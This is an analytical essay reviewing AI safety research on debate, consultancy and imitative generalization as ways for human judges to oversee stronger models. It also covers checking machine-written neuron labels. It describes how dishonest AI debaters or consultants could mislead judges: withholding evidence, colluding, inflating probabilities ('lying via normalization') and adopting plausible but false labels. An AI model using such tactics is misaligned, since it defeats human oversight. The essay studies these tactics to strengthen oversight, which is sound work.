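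For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, using one to three short extracts as support. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could see the story, though few people could have read it in that time. Some also saw the extracts, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments. In a sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment.

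Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of highlighted quotation from the story. The judge gave a probability after each round and decided when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

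Michael and colleagues compared debate with a format they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case for ordinary training on human approval, in which a model learns to say whatever its raters find convincing. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as all the debaters and consultants, and both people and language models as judges. Debates lasted three rounds, and each speech was the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

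| Experiment | Judges' view of the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 67.7–71.7%* | 72.3–74.0% with extracts only; 62.5–70.2% with the story only* |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with extracts only |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
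| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts | Quotations only | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy; 60% with the question only |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Quotations only | 76% | 54% with consultancy; 48% with the question only |

*The range reflects different ways of choosing the wrong answer.

The 2022 experiments and the later ones compared debate with different things, so debate's apparent failure in 2022 does not contradict its apparent success later. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to well-chosen extracts helped judges, and found no benefit. The later teams tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one expert who may be lying.

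A further test by Khan and colleagues suggests that the two sets of results agree. They gave AI judges only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because free text made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead them. So debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by showing the judge the right passages. That is still very useful if she has a library to search. But the passages of a real z may be harder to interpret than lines from a short story, and then she would need the arguments too.

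### How the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read cases in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about 25 in each format with human experts, and classified the causes. A case could have several causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The evidence was in the story, but the consultant had no reason to mention it. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

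An opponent helps, but the judge then depends on the opponent being thorough. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't present important evidence when it was needed. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after the opening round, before either side could reply. With AI debaters, Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of error was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it chose poor quotations. These debaters had complete access to a story that takes perhaps twenty minutes to read. I expect debaters would miss many more passages in a text that none of them could read in full.

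Letting the judge ask questions helps her clear up confusion about what she has already heard, but she can't easily ask about a passage she doesn't know exists. In an informal trial described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a lay judge sided with the liar in a debate about computer science because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater never realized this and so never corrected it. Letting the judge ask questions throughout the next debate fixed the problem. However, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

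The likelihood judgment is a probability, so the judge's calibration also matters. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were correct 88% of the time. If a judge says 95% and is right 88% of the time, z's score is on average about 0.04 units lower per question than if she had said 88%. Over 1,000 questions, z loses nearly 40 units, twice the gap in human prior between the wolf-like-dog rule and the white-pixels rule. An equal loss for every candidate z would do no harm, but a z with many obscure exceptions would probably lose more. Overconfidence may be fixable, since the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment tended to be underconfident in debates.

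### Better debaters and better liars

Developers would need to train debaters for questions without known answers, where they can't reward a debater for being right but can reward it for winning. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion improved the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

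*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves, which raised judge accuracy modestly, by about 4%. It also compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears two consultants, one for each answer, who trained without an opponent. When each side speaks only once, the two formats look the same to the judge, but she is more accurate with speakers who trained as debaters. Practice against an opponent seems to make a speaker more useful to the judge even when neither side can reply.

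The optimistic reading may be wrong because developers had trained these models to be helpful and honest, which may have left them poor liars. GPT-4 was a poor liar in the 2023 experiment. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that it gave itself away by lying badly. Far more capable models are now available, and these results are weak evidence of how a judge would fare against one that was good at arguing for falsehoods.

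The debaters might also collude. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how debate changes as debaters and judges get stronger, on QuALITY among other tasks. Its results suggest that a model specialized in judging may hold up even against extremely persuasive debaters. But the experiment assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and the paper warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If both debaters preferred the judge not to know about the footnote, neither would quote it, and the debate would look ordinary to her.

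### When the judge has more to go on

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but it did not beat letting the judge read the text. They did not consider this strong evidence for debate, but remained optimistic about it.

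A judge of z can't read z, so it matters little if debate leaves her less accurate than a judge who reads the text. It is more worrying that, on tasks without a hidden text, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. The benefit in the hidden-text experiments may therefore come mostly from giving the judge information she lacked. Advanced debaters will probably also reason better than she does, and a quotation won't help her if she can't follow what it implies.

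*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposes an answer, a second criticizes it, and a weaker model judges. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken.

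This matters if we want the judge to endorse a prediction on grounds she can assess. An assistant's objection should prompt her to check the prediction, but it can make her stop checking. In the dog example, she should read the scale when she hears about the weight rule, not just note that an expert disagrees. In the same experiments, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Using only one critique would take much less work, but I doubt the result carries over to a z full of qualifications, where the objection itself may have an exception.

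The judge's own beliefs also complicate matters. The QuALITY stories are fiction, so she rarely has an opinion beforehand, and in 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues her starting confidence was between 45% and 55%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on factual claims about COVID-19, about which most people already had views. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy more, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

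So debate can help people who start with opinions, at least when their task is to find the truth. But a judge of z must predict as though z were true, even when she thinks one of its claims about the virus is false, and leave her objection for the human prior. No one in the COVID-19 experiment had to do this.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares different judges of the same debater, measuring what they believe before the debate as well as what they conclude. The difference between people and weaker models matters here because a model has to stand in for the person on nearly every question. If weak models don't correct their judgments as people do, developers can't save money by giving debate transcripts to an ordinary weak model. They have to train the stand-in on verdicts that people reached, and check that it changes its judgment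 where they did.

### Summaries in place of opponents

The closest counterpart to amplification is the book-summarizing experiment by Wu and colleagues. Its summaries often lost details and missed context, and both faults would cause trouble for a judge who relied on summaries of z.

A detail has to survive every level of summary to reach her. If the footnote about body weight has a 90% chance of surviving each level, it will get through four levels 66% of the time and through all twelve levels of the tree with a trillion leaves 28% of the time. The rule and its exception are in different volumes, so an assistant summarizing the volume on body weight might reasonably treat the footnote as a minor point about diet, not knowing that a breed identification depends on it.

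The likelihood judgment is easier than summarizing a novel in one respect, because the judge already has the question when she sends her assistants into z. She can ask each of them whether its portion contains anything about a wolf-like dog that weighs 40 kilograms, whereas the book summarizers had to guess what a reader would want to know. I therefore expect fewer omissions than in the book experiment. The assistants still have to recognize relevant passages, which is easy if a passage mentions wolf-like dogs, and difficult if it states a general principle about bone density from which the breed follows in several steps.

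### How the real task differs

The stories are tiny compared with the z that Christiano had in mind. Human debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or about 175 words out of 5,000. In a trillion-word library, 175 words would be one word in nearly six billion. The debaters could also read the whole story before arguing, but a debater with a library would have to rely on an index or on what it retained from training.

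A person wrote each story and meant it to make sense, whereas z would come from a search that keeps whatever scores well. If one volume of z classifies every wolf-like dog over 35 kilograms as a malamute and another describes a healthy 45-kilogram husky, the judge can't follow the instruction to "assume that everything in z is true". The judge would have to decide which passage to give more weight, and different judges might decide differently. The human prior should penalize contradictions, but some are likely to remain in a text of that size.

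The stories are also true by stipulation. If the story says that the ship landed on Mars, then it did, so a judge who correctly works out what the text implies will give the correct answer. The experimenters have an answer key, which they need to measure accuracy.

The judge has to say what z implies. The labels in D don't reliably show whether she has done so correctly, because they record what is true of the world, and z may be wrong. Suppose z describes malamutes badly, so that anyone who follows it will call a certain malamute a husky. A judge who uses z faithfully will give the wrong answer, and z's score will drop, as it should. If she or her debaters know the dog is a malamute and she answers "malamute", she will agree with the label and z will score higher than it should, so a judge can be accurate on D while making poor use of z.

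Researchers could test for this directly by writing a guide to dog breeds with deliberate mistakes, listing what the guide implies about a set of photographs, and checking whether assisted judges answer according to the guide or the facts. This is practical if the guide is short enough for the researchers to work out its implications themselves. For a z as long as a library, they would need assisted judges to work out the implications.

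## Judging how plausible the whole world model is

A prediction may need only a few passages of z, but Prior(z) concerns every statement in z and how the statements depend on one another.

Irving examined this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which also contains his discussion with Rohin Shah and a commentary by Evan Hubinger, two other AI safety researchers. He thought people could plausibly put a probability on a single statement about huskies if they could also ask what "husky" or "fluffy" means in z. He didn't see how they could combine such judgments into one probability for all of z.

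### The cost of many small doubts

Suppose z contains 1,000 independent claims, and the judge is 99% sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the log prior in the score is about −10.

A low figure is not a problem in itself, because the search only compares candidates. Each of these claims lowers z's figure by about 0.01 units, so it is worth including if it improves the log likelihood on D by more than that. This seems a sensible penalty for length.

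z can also avoid some of the cost by stating its own uncertainty. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) treats the prior as a KL divergence, a measure of how far z's probabilities are from the person's, so a claim costs nothing if z gives it a probability of 99% and the person agrees. But the divergence covers joint probabilities too, so the judge still needs to know how the claims in z depend on one another.

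### Four huskies and a tomato

Irving's example has five statements. Four are paraphrases of the wolf-like-dog rule that differ only in details such as "big" in place of "large". The fifth is that tomatoes are usually red. Irving supposes that each has a probability of 0.9.

If one of the husky statements is true, the others almost certainly are too, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. The tomato statement is unrelated, so the probability that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A judge who treated all five as independent would get 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

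That error is small, but it grows with repetition. A hundred paraphrases have a joint probability of about 0.9, but treating them as independent gives 0.00003. That would lower z's log prior by ten units, half the gap between the wolf-like-dog rule and the white-pixels rule. A debater who wanted the judge to reject z could present the paraphrases as a hundred separate doubts. Irving calls this kind of tactic "lying with statistics".

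Irving objects to the obvious remedy of sorting the statements into groups of near-synonyms and counting each group once, because a neural network can generate statements that shade into one another. Each sentence corresponds to a point in a continuous space inside the network, so moving gradually from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence produces a series of sentences in between. Neighbours in the series are strongly correlated and the two ends are independent, but there is no natural place to divide the series into groups. The network can also take smaller steps and produce more neighbours, so a statement may depend on a very large number of others.

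Mathematics would offer some help if each statement depended on only a few others. Barvinok (2025), in *Computing the probability of intersection*, considers n unwanted events, which here would be "statement 1 is false", "statement 2 is false" and so on. He assumes that each event is rare and shares underlying causes with at most Δ others. The probability that none of them happens can then be approximated to any desired accuracy from the probabilities of small groups of events, whose size grows only with the logarithm of n.

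However, even in the most lenient case, the theorem requires each statement to have less than a 1 in 3,375 chance of being false, so 99% confidence is far too low. The required confidence rises with Δ, and the groups can grow exponentially with Δ. A z full of paraphrases has a large Δ, so the theorem is little help in the case Irving describes.

### Shah's debate by halving

Shah suggested that ordinary debate could settle the probability of z. P(z) is the probability of the first half of z multiplied by the probability of the second half if the first is true. In his example, one debater puts P(z) at 10⁻³⁰, from 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second. The opponent accepts the figure for the first half but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, which makes P(z) 10⁻²⁴.

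The debaters then split the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they disagree about a single sentence. Even if z has 100 billion sentences, this takes only about 37 rounds. At the end, one debater claims that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given everything else in z. He argues that the sentence has a probability of 0.99 by itself, and that nothing else in z materially changes that.

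Irving objected that the AI systems do all the halving, and the human judges only one or two statements at the end. If this gives the right answer for z, the probability of the whole must be computable from judgments about pairs. He called the general version the n-way assumption: P(z) can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. He admitted he was being vague, and did not say how to do the computation.

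Shah answered that the last step needs more than a judgment about one or two statements. It also depends on whether the rest of z changes the probability of the husky sentence, which the debaters can argue about by quoting from z. If that is impossible, he asked, wouldn't ordinary debate be impossible too? Irving replied that debate can work for some questions and fail for others. Neither knew what the transcripts would look like or whether a person could check them, and Irving took this as evidence that a suitable protocol may not exist, or may at least take work to find.

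Shah's answer works when the judgment depends on one passage. If a distant footnote says that "husky" refers to a breed of sheep, the opponent can quote it. But if a thousand passages each make the sentence slightly less probable, no short quotation will show the judge their combined effect.

The halving has a similar weakness. Shah's debaters disagree about the probability of the second half by a factor of a million (10⁻¹⁷ versus 10⁻¹¹). If the whole disagreement is about one sentence, the judge can probably see who is right. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 sentences, the debaters differ by only 1.4% on each, for example 99% versus 97.6%. A person can't reliably tell these apart, but over 1,000 sentences the differences multiply to a factor of a million.

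### Why judgments about pairs are not enough

An example with two coin tosses, whose four possible results are equally likely, shows that the n-way assumption fails for pairs. The example uses three statements: "the first coin landed heads", "the second coin landed heads", and a third from the table.

| Third statement | Each statement alone | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coins match" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
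| "The coins differ" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the third statement is "the coins match", any two of the statements are true together only when both coins land heads, and then all three are true. If it is "the coins differ", each pair is still true in one of the four results, but all three are never true at once. The single statements and the pairs have the same probabilities in both rows, so any formula that used only those probabilities would give the same answer for both rows and be wrong for at least one.

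A dishonest debater could truthfully show the judge that every pair of the three statements is compatible, and leave her to conclude that all three are compatible together. She would notice the contradiction in a text of three sentences, but she could miss it in a library, where the statements might be in different volumes.

Larger groups don't remove the problem. Suppose someone tosses ten fair coins, and there is one statement for each coin, that it landed heads. An eleventh statement is that the number of heads is odd. Any ten of these eleven statements have a joint probability of 1/1,024, just as if they were independent. But all eleven can't be true together, because ten is an even number.

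*The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff, 2008) studies how misleading it can be to judge a whole from small groups of its parts. Take again the 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely to be true, and suppose the judge has correctly found that every pair is independent. The probability that all 1,000 are true could still be anything from 0 to about 0.09. It reaches 0.09 if all the statements are true 9% of the time, exactly ten are false 1% of the time, and exactly eleven are false the other 90%, with the false ones picked at random. Each statement is then true 99% of the time and every pair is independent, but the probability that all are true is about 2,000 times the 0.00004 that full independence would give.

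*Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) traces the general question to George Boole in the 19th century. The classical method adds the probabilities of single events, subtracts those of pairs, adds those of triples, and so on. Stopping early gives an upper or lower bound. For the 1,000 independent statements, stopping after the single statements gives an upper bound of 10 on the probability of at least one falsehood, and stopping after the pairs gives a lower bound of −40. Neither is useful, since a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Better bounds exist, but finding the best possible one is NP-hard, according to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026), so no efficient general method is known.

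### Comparing two versions of z

A reader of Barnes's account had raised much the same problem. He had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to many big claims that might interact in complicated ways. Barnes replied that the person would have AI assistance and would only have to judge whether a change to z made it more or less plausible, without calculating the prior. Barnes wasn't sure how serious the obstacle would be in practice.

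Comparing versions helps a great deal when the change is small. Suppose one version of z puts the weight above which a wolf-like dog must be a malamute at 35 kilograms, and another puts it at 45. If s is the old sentence and s′ the new one, then

Prior(z′) / Prior(z) = P(s′ | rest of z) / P(s | rest of z).

The probability of everything else in z cancels out, however small it is, so the judge only has to say which threshold is more plausible given the rest of z. Her assistants still have to find the relevant passages, such as a description of a healthy 40-kilogram husky in another volume. This search is much like the one they do for a prediction, so comparing versions turns the hardest part of judging the prior into a more familiar task.

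It helps less when the change is large. If the search adjusts a compact code, a small adjustment might alter thousands of passages, and the judge would then have to compare two whole world models.

Small errors can also build up. Suppose the judge tends to favour each new version by 1% more than she should. After 1,000 changes she will have overrated z by a factor of about 21,000, or ten log units. Developers could test for this bias by making a series of changes that ends with the original text. The judge's ratios should multiply to 1, but with a 1% bias over 1,000 changes they would multiply to about 21,000.

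### Judging more statements at a time

If pairs aren't enough, the judge could consider larger groups, of size n. Shah expected that n would have to rise as AI systems became more intelligent, because a more capable system would be better at finding deceptive arguments that exploit the difference between the n-way assumption and the truth.

Larger groups narrow the range. The table applies a formula from Peled and colleagues to the 1,000 statements at 99%, assuming every group of the given size looks independent.

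| Statements per group | Highest possible probability that all 1,000 are true | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 499,500 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 41 billion |
| 10 | 0.00065 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 20 | 0.00007 | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ |

With groups of twenty, the ceiling is less than twice the value for full independence. But nobody could examine 10⁴¹ groups, and few people can keep track of how even ten statements interact. Results by Linial and Nisan, which Barvinok summarizes, show that the groups must get larger as z grows. If the statements can depend on each other in any way, estimating the probability that at least one of n statements is false takes groups of roughly √n statements, which is over 300,000 for 100 billion sentences. Even a good estimate of that probability would give little information about Prior(z), because at least one sentence in a library that size is almost certainly false.

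The judge might not need every group if her assistants could pick the right ones, and Irving was hopeful about this. His example is a Wiener process, a mathematical model of a randomly moving particle. Once you know where the particle is at noon, knowing its morning path doesn't help you predict its afternoon path, so pairs of moments are enough to describe the whole path.

Some sets of statements may work the same way. Suppose the four husky paraphrases form a chain in which each depends directly only on its neighbours, and each neighbouring pair has a joint probability of 0.89. The probability of all four is then 0.89³ / 0.9², or about 0.87, whereas assuming independence would give 0.66. The judge has used only three pairs. But someone has to establish that the chain has no other links, which would be hard in a z where a footnote about body weight can change the identification of a breed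 thousands of pages away.

Another option is to treat statements as independent until a debater points out a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies this kind of reasoning in mathematics, where it often gives sensible estimates. No formal theory of it exists yet, and the paper explains why its own simple method is inadequate. It also gives examples in which cherry-picking keeps the estimates from settling on reasonable values in any finite time. Debaters have a strong incentive to cherry-pick, with one mentioning only the connections that make z more plausible and the other only those that make it less plausible. Their selections might balance out, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

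### Safety margins

Irving disagreed with Shah's view that a sufficiently intelligent system would eventually exploit any assumption that isn't exactly true. He compared the problem to rounding errors in computer arithmetic. For some calculations, mathematicians can prove that the rounding error stays within a certain limit, so even a very clever adversary can't find inputs that exceed it. If the n-way assumption is nearly true in a similar sense, a fixed safety margin might be enough.

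This is a good reply to the general argument, but someone still has to work out how large the margin should be. The coin example shows that no finite margin can cover every kind of dependence, because the same judgments about pairs are compatible with a log prior of −1.4 or minus infinity. Developers would first have to rule out hidden contradictions of this sort. Irving accepted that developers would need to understand how the assumption fails before choosing a margin.

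He later worked on a debate protocol with a formal safety margin. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into a few subclaims. A second, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so it has to specify how the subclaims depend on one another. This is possible only when there are few subclaims, because ten have 1,024 combinations and forty have over a trillion.

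The margin comes from a requirement called stability. If the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies find this would still hold if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed, and here ρ is 4. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments in its favour, because it can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

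Unfortunately, "everything in z is true" is about as unstable as a claim can be, because one false statement refutes it. With 1,000 statements, ρ is 1,000, because if each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, something in z is always wrong. The prover could keep ρ at 2 for each split by dividing z into halves, quarters and so on, but the reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks with every level and is only 1/2,048 after ten. The protocol also settles only yes-or-no questions, so it would need further work to produce a number for the prior.

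Specialists have found this kind of reasoning difficult too. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

### Leaving some questions unresolved

Irving also suggested that the judge could admit uncertainty instead of answering questions that the procedure can't resolve. According to Irving, Christiano hoped that amplification and debate would reproduce the structure of the network's reasoning almost exactly. Irving doubted that this was practical. He hoped that the procedure could resolve enough questions for people to manage without answers to the rest.

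The judge can easily decline to assess a prediction by saying that she doesn't know what breed the dog is. Declining is harder for the prior, because every unresolved connection between statements affects the score of z. She could give a range instead of a number, and the search could accept a change only if the new version scored higher throughout the range. That would be cautious, but if the ranges were wide, the search might accept hardly any changes.

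Shah asked Irving which defence of the n-way assumption he favoured. Irving chose a weaker version of the claim that the assumption holds, which allows for the exceptions. He added that he wasn't sure imitative generalization works at all.

### Lying via normalization

The probabilities of a complete set of competing possibilities must add up to 1, a requirement called normalization. A debater can break this requirement without contradicting himself in any single debate.

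Suppose z covers the origin of the husky, and exactly one of 1,000 valleys is the right answer. Each debate can cover at most 20 valleys. Whenever a valley comes up, a dishonest debater gives it a 5% chance of being the right one. His figures never total more than 100% within one debate, so the judge sees nothing wrong. Across debates covering all 1,000 valleys, they total 5,000%, so on average he has overstated each valley's chances by a factor of 50.

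Irving calls this strategy "lie via normalization". In his version, the statements form an enormous ring in which each gradually blends into the next, and any one argument covers only part of the ring. The debater makes whichever part is being discussed seem probable.

Irving uses the ring to show how his view of imitative generalization changed as he wrote. He first suspected that its best version would amount to ordinary debate with cross-examination, in which debaters question each other about their claims. He came to think that scoring z as a whole adds something new, because it requires estimating the total probability. The procedure could sample statements from all around the ring, detect that their probabilities were too high, and train the network to lower them. In the valley example, 100 random valleys would have an average probability of 5%, which is enough to show that the probabilities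 of all the valleys add up to about 50 instead of 1.

Random sampling would usually miss a more concentrated lie. If the debater gives three valleys 90% each and the rest almost nothing, the total is 270%, but a sample of 100 valleys misses all three about 73% of the time. An opponent who knew which three could bring them up in a single debate, so sampling and debate would be more useful together than alone.

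### Consistency across separate debates

In cross-examination, a debater questions several copies of its opponent that can't communicate with one another, and shows the judge any contradictions in their answers. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues worked on this method in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* and credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss for the idea. The usual form of cross-examination finds contradictions only within one debate.

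To show why this may not be enough, Irving borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. In his Marginal Revolution blog post *Consistency about elasticities* (2021), Cowen asked whether it was consistent to favour both government stimulus and a higher minimum wage. Supply is elastic if producers respond strongly to a change in price. Cowen argued that stimulus works well only if supply is elastic, because the extra spending then leads to more output. But he said a higher minimum wage does little harm only if supply is inelastic, because producers then cut output and jobs very little when their costs rise.

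Suppose the world model z gives an 80% probability to each of the claims "stimulus makes sense" and "a higher minimum wage makes sense". A judge who treated them as independent would put their joint probability at 64%. But Irving assumed for the sake of the example that they can't both be true, in which case their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%.

If both policies come up in one debate, the opponent can ask whether supply is elastic, and either answer undermines one of the claims. But if one person asks about stimulus and another asks about the minimum wage a week later, the AI system can give a different account of supply each time without contradicting itself within either debate.

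Hubinger proposed extending cross-examination to cover this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not yet seen the current question. He called this copy the "zeroth debater". In a debate about stimulus, for example, the debater could ask the copy about the minimum wage and show the judge that its answer assumes inelastic supply. The opponent would then have to stay consistent across every question anyone might ask, which is close to requiring a single coherent z.

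However, an apparent contradiction may not be a real one. In Econlib's *Supply and aggregate supply are unrelated concepts*, the economist Scott Sumner replied to Cowen that stimulus depends on short-run supply in the whole economy, while the minimum wage depends on long-run supply in particular industries. He considers these completely different, so a person could consistently favour both policies. In a follow-up, *But not all those elasticities are the same…* (2021), Cowen granted that the elasticities differ. He still wanted people to explain how the elasticities they assume fit together, and thought many people's views required supply to respond more in the short run than in the long run, which is harder to defend.

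A judge who penalized z for every apparent conflict would therefore penalize it for distinctions that may be correct. Cross-examination can find the conflict, but she then has to settle a disagreement between economists to know whether the conflict counts against z. The debaters can help her with that, as with any other question.

Finding the conflicts is also a large job. A z with 100 billion sentences has about 5 × 10²¹ pairs, so the assistants could check only the pairs they had some reason to suspect. Checking pairs would also miss conflicts like the one in the coin example, which appears only when all three statements are considered together.

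Hubinger recognized that some inconsistencies may involve too many statements for a person to see at once. He suggested letting the transcript link to longer arguments. The judge would read only a small part herself, but she could pass a link back to an AI system and ask about the material behind it, relying on the system's account of text she had not read. In theory this greatly enlarges the class of problems she could settle, though Hubinger called the practical implications very unclear.

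## Checking machine-written labels when the world model is a neural network

When the world model z is a neural network with notes on its parts, the judge has to check whether each note describes its part correctly. She doesn't have this extra task when z is text, because she can understand each sentence directly.

Barnes's search adjusts the weights and the notes together, but the likelihoods do little to keep the notes accurate, because the person assumes the notes are true when she runs the network. If the snow detector is labeled "husky detector", she still gives the right answer for every husky in D. On D*, the detector doesn't respond to a husky on grass, so she picks another breed.

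### What the human prior can catch

Barnes hopes the human prior will penalize this z. A real husky detector should depend on detectors for ears, tail and coat. If the person sees that a "snow detector" can activate the "husky detector" without those detectors, she can reject z as implausible.

This works if the label on the snow detector is right. But the search could relabel it "thick pale fur". The notes would then describe a fur detector feeding a husky detector, as she would expect. The change raises the prior without worsening the fit to D. To discover the mistake, she has to compare the notes with what the parts do, because comparing the notes with one another won't reveal it.

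She can check the label without knowing any breeds by running the network on photographs of a short-haired dog in snow and a fluffy dog on grass. If the part labeled "fur" responds to the first photograph and not the second, the label is wrong. She can also change the part's response by hand and see whether the network's answer changes. The photographs test what makes the part respond, while the intervention tests how its response affects the answer, and a label can be right about only one of these.

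### Microscope AI

In microscope AI, people study a trained network and then do the task themselves. Barnes gives two reasons to think this is safer than using the network. Developers never have to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect what the network has learned before anyone relies on it. If they find a concept that generalizes badly, they can leave it out or remove it from the network.

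Missing labels matter less in microscope AI than in an annotated z. If nobody works out what some part of the network does in microscope AI, people fail to learn something. But an annotated z still runs on every photograph, so an unlabelled part can influence the answer without the judge knowing. The black boxes save her from working through pixels, and they could also contain a bad rule that she doesn't see.

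Microscope AI also creates less incentive for misleading labels, because the weights are fixed before anyone describes them and the people describing them want to be right. Barnes's joint search, by contrast, rewards any label that makes z sound more plausible. That search has only been proposed, and the experiments so far have labelled already trained networks, so their results probably overstate how reliable labels would be under the search.

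### Scoring a label by what it predicts

People used to label neurons by looking at the inputs that set them off, which is too slow for a large network. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the job for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activation, meaning the strength of its response, marked on each token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
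2. GPT-4 receives the explanation without the activations and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

The score depends on the neuron's real activity, so GPT-4 can't give a high mark to a label that doesn't help predict that activity. But GPT-4 both writes and uses the label, and no person checks it.

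OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, but well under 1% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved with more capable explainers, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method also worked poorly on larger networks. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and others may represent concepts that people have no word for.

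A high score also doesn't show what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make the rest of the network predict a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test on 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each label, and collected other sentences in which the neuron responded. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

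In the audit of these 300 labels, the neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fit their labels, and only 50% of the words they responded to fit. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to a mention of Thursday but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels' GPT-4 scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.1) with their audit results.

The scoring method explains much of this. GPT-4's score came from ten passages per neuron, the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong whenever "2001" appears. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.05% chance of including it. EleutherAI, a research group, found the same weakness in several later scoring methods. Random examples are a poor test of whether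 a label is too broad, and the problem gets worse as the labelled parts become more specialized.

The same test would be weak against the false husky label. The five strongest responses would all come from snowy scenes, probably many of them with huskies. If 1% of the photographs show another breed on snow, a random sample of five has about a 5% chance of including such a photograph. D has no photographs of huskies on grass, so no random sample of it could include one. An assistant who suspects that the responses are to snow can find a good counterexample in minutes, so it makes sense to have an opponent choose the test cases.

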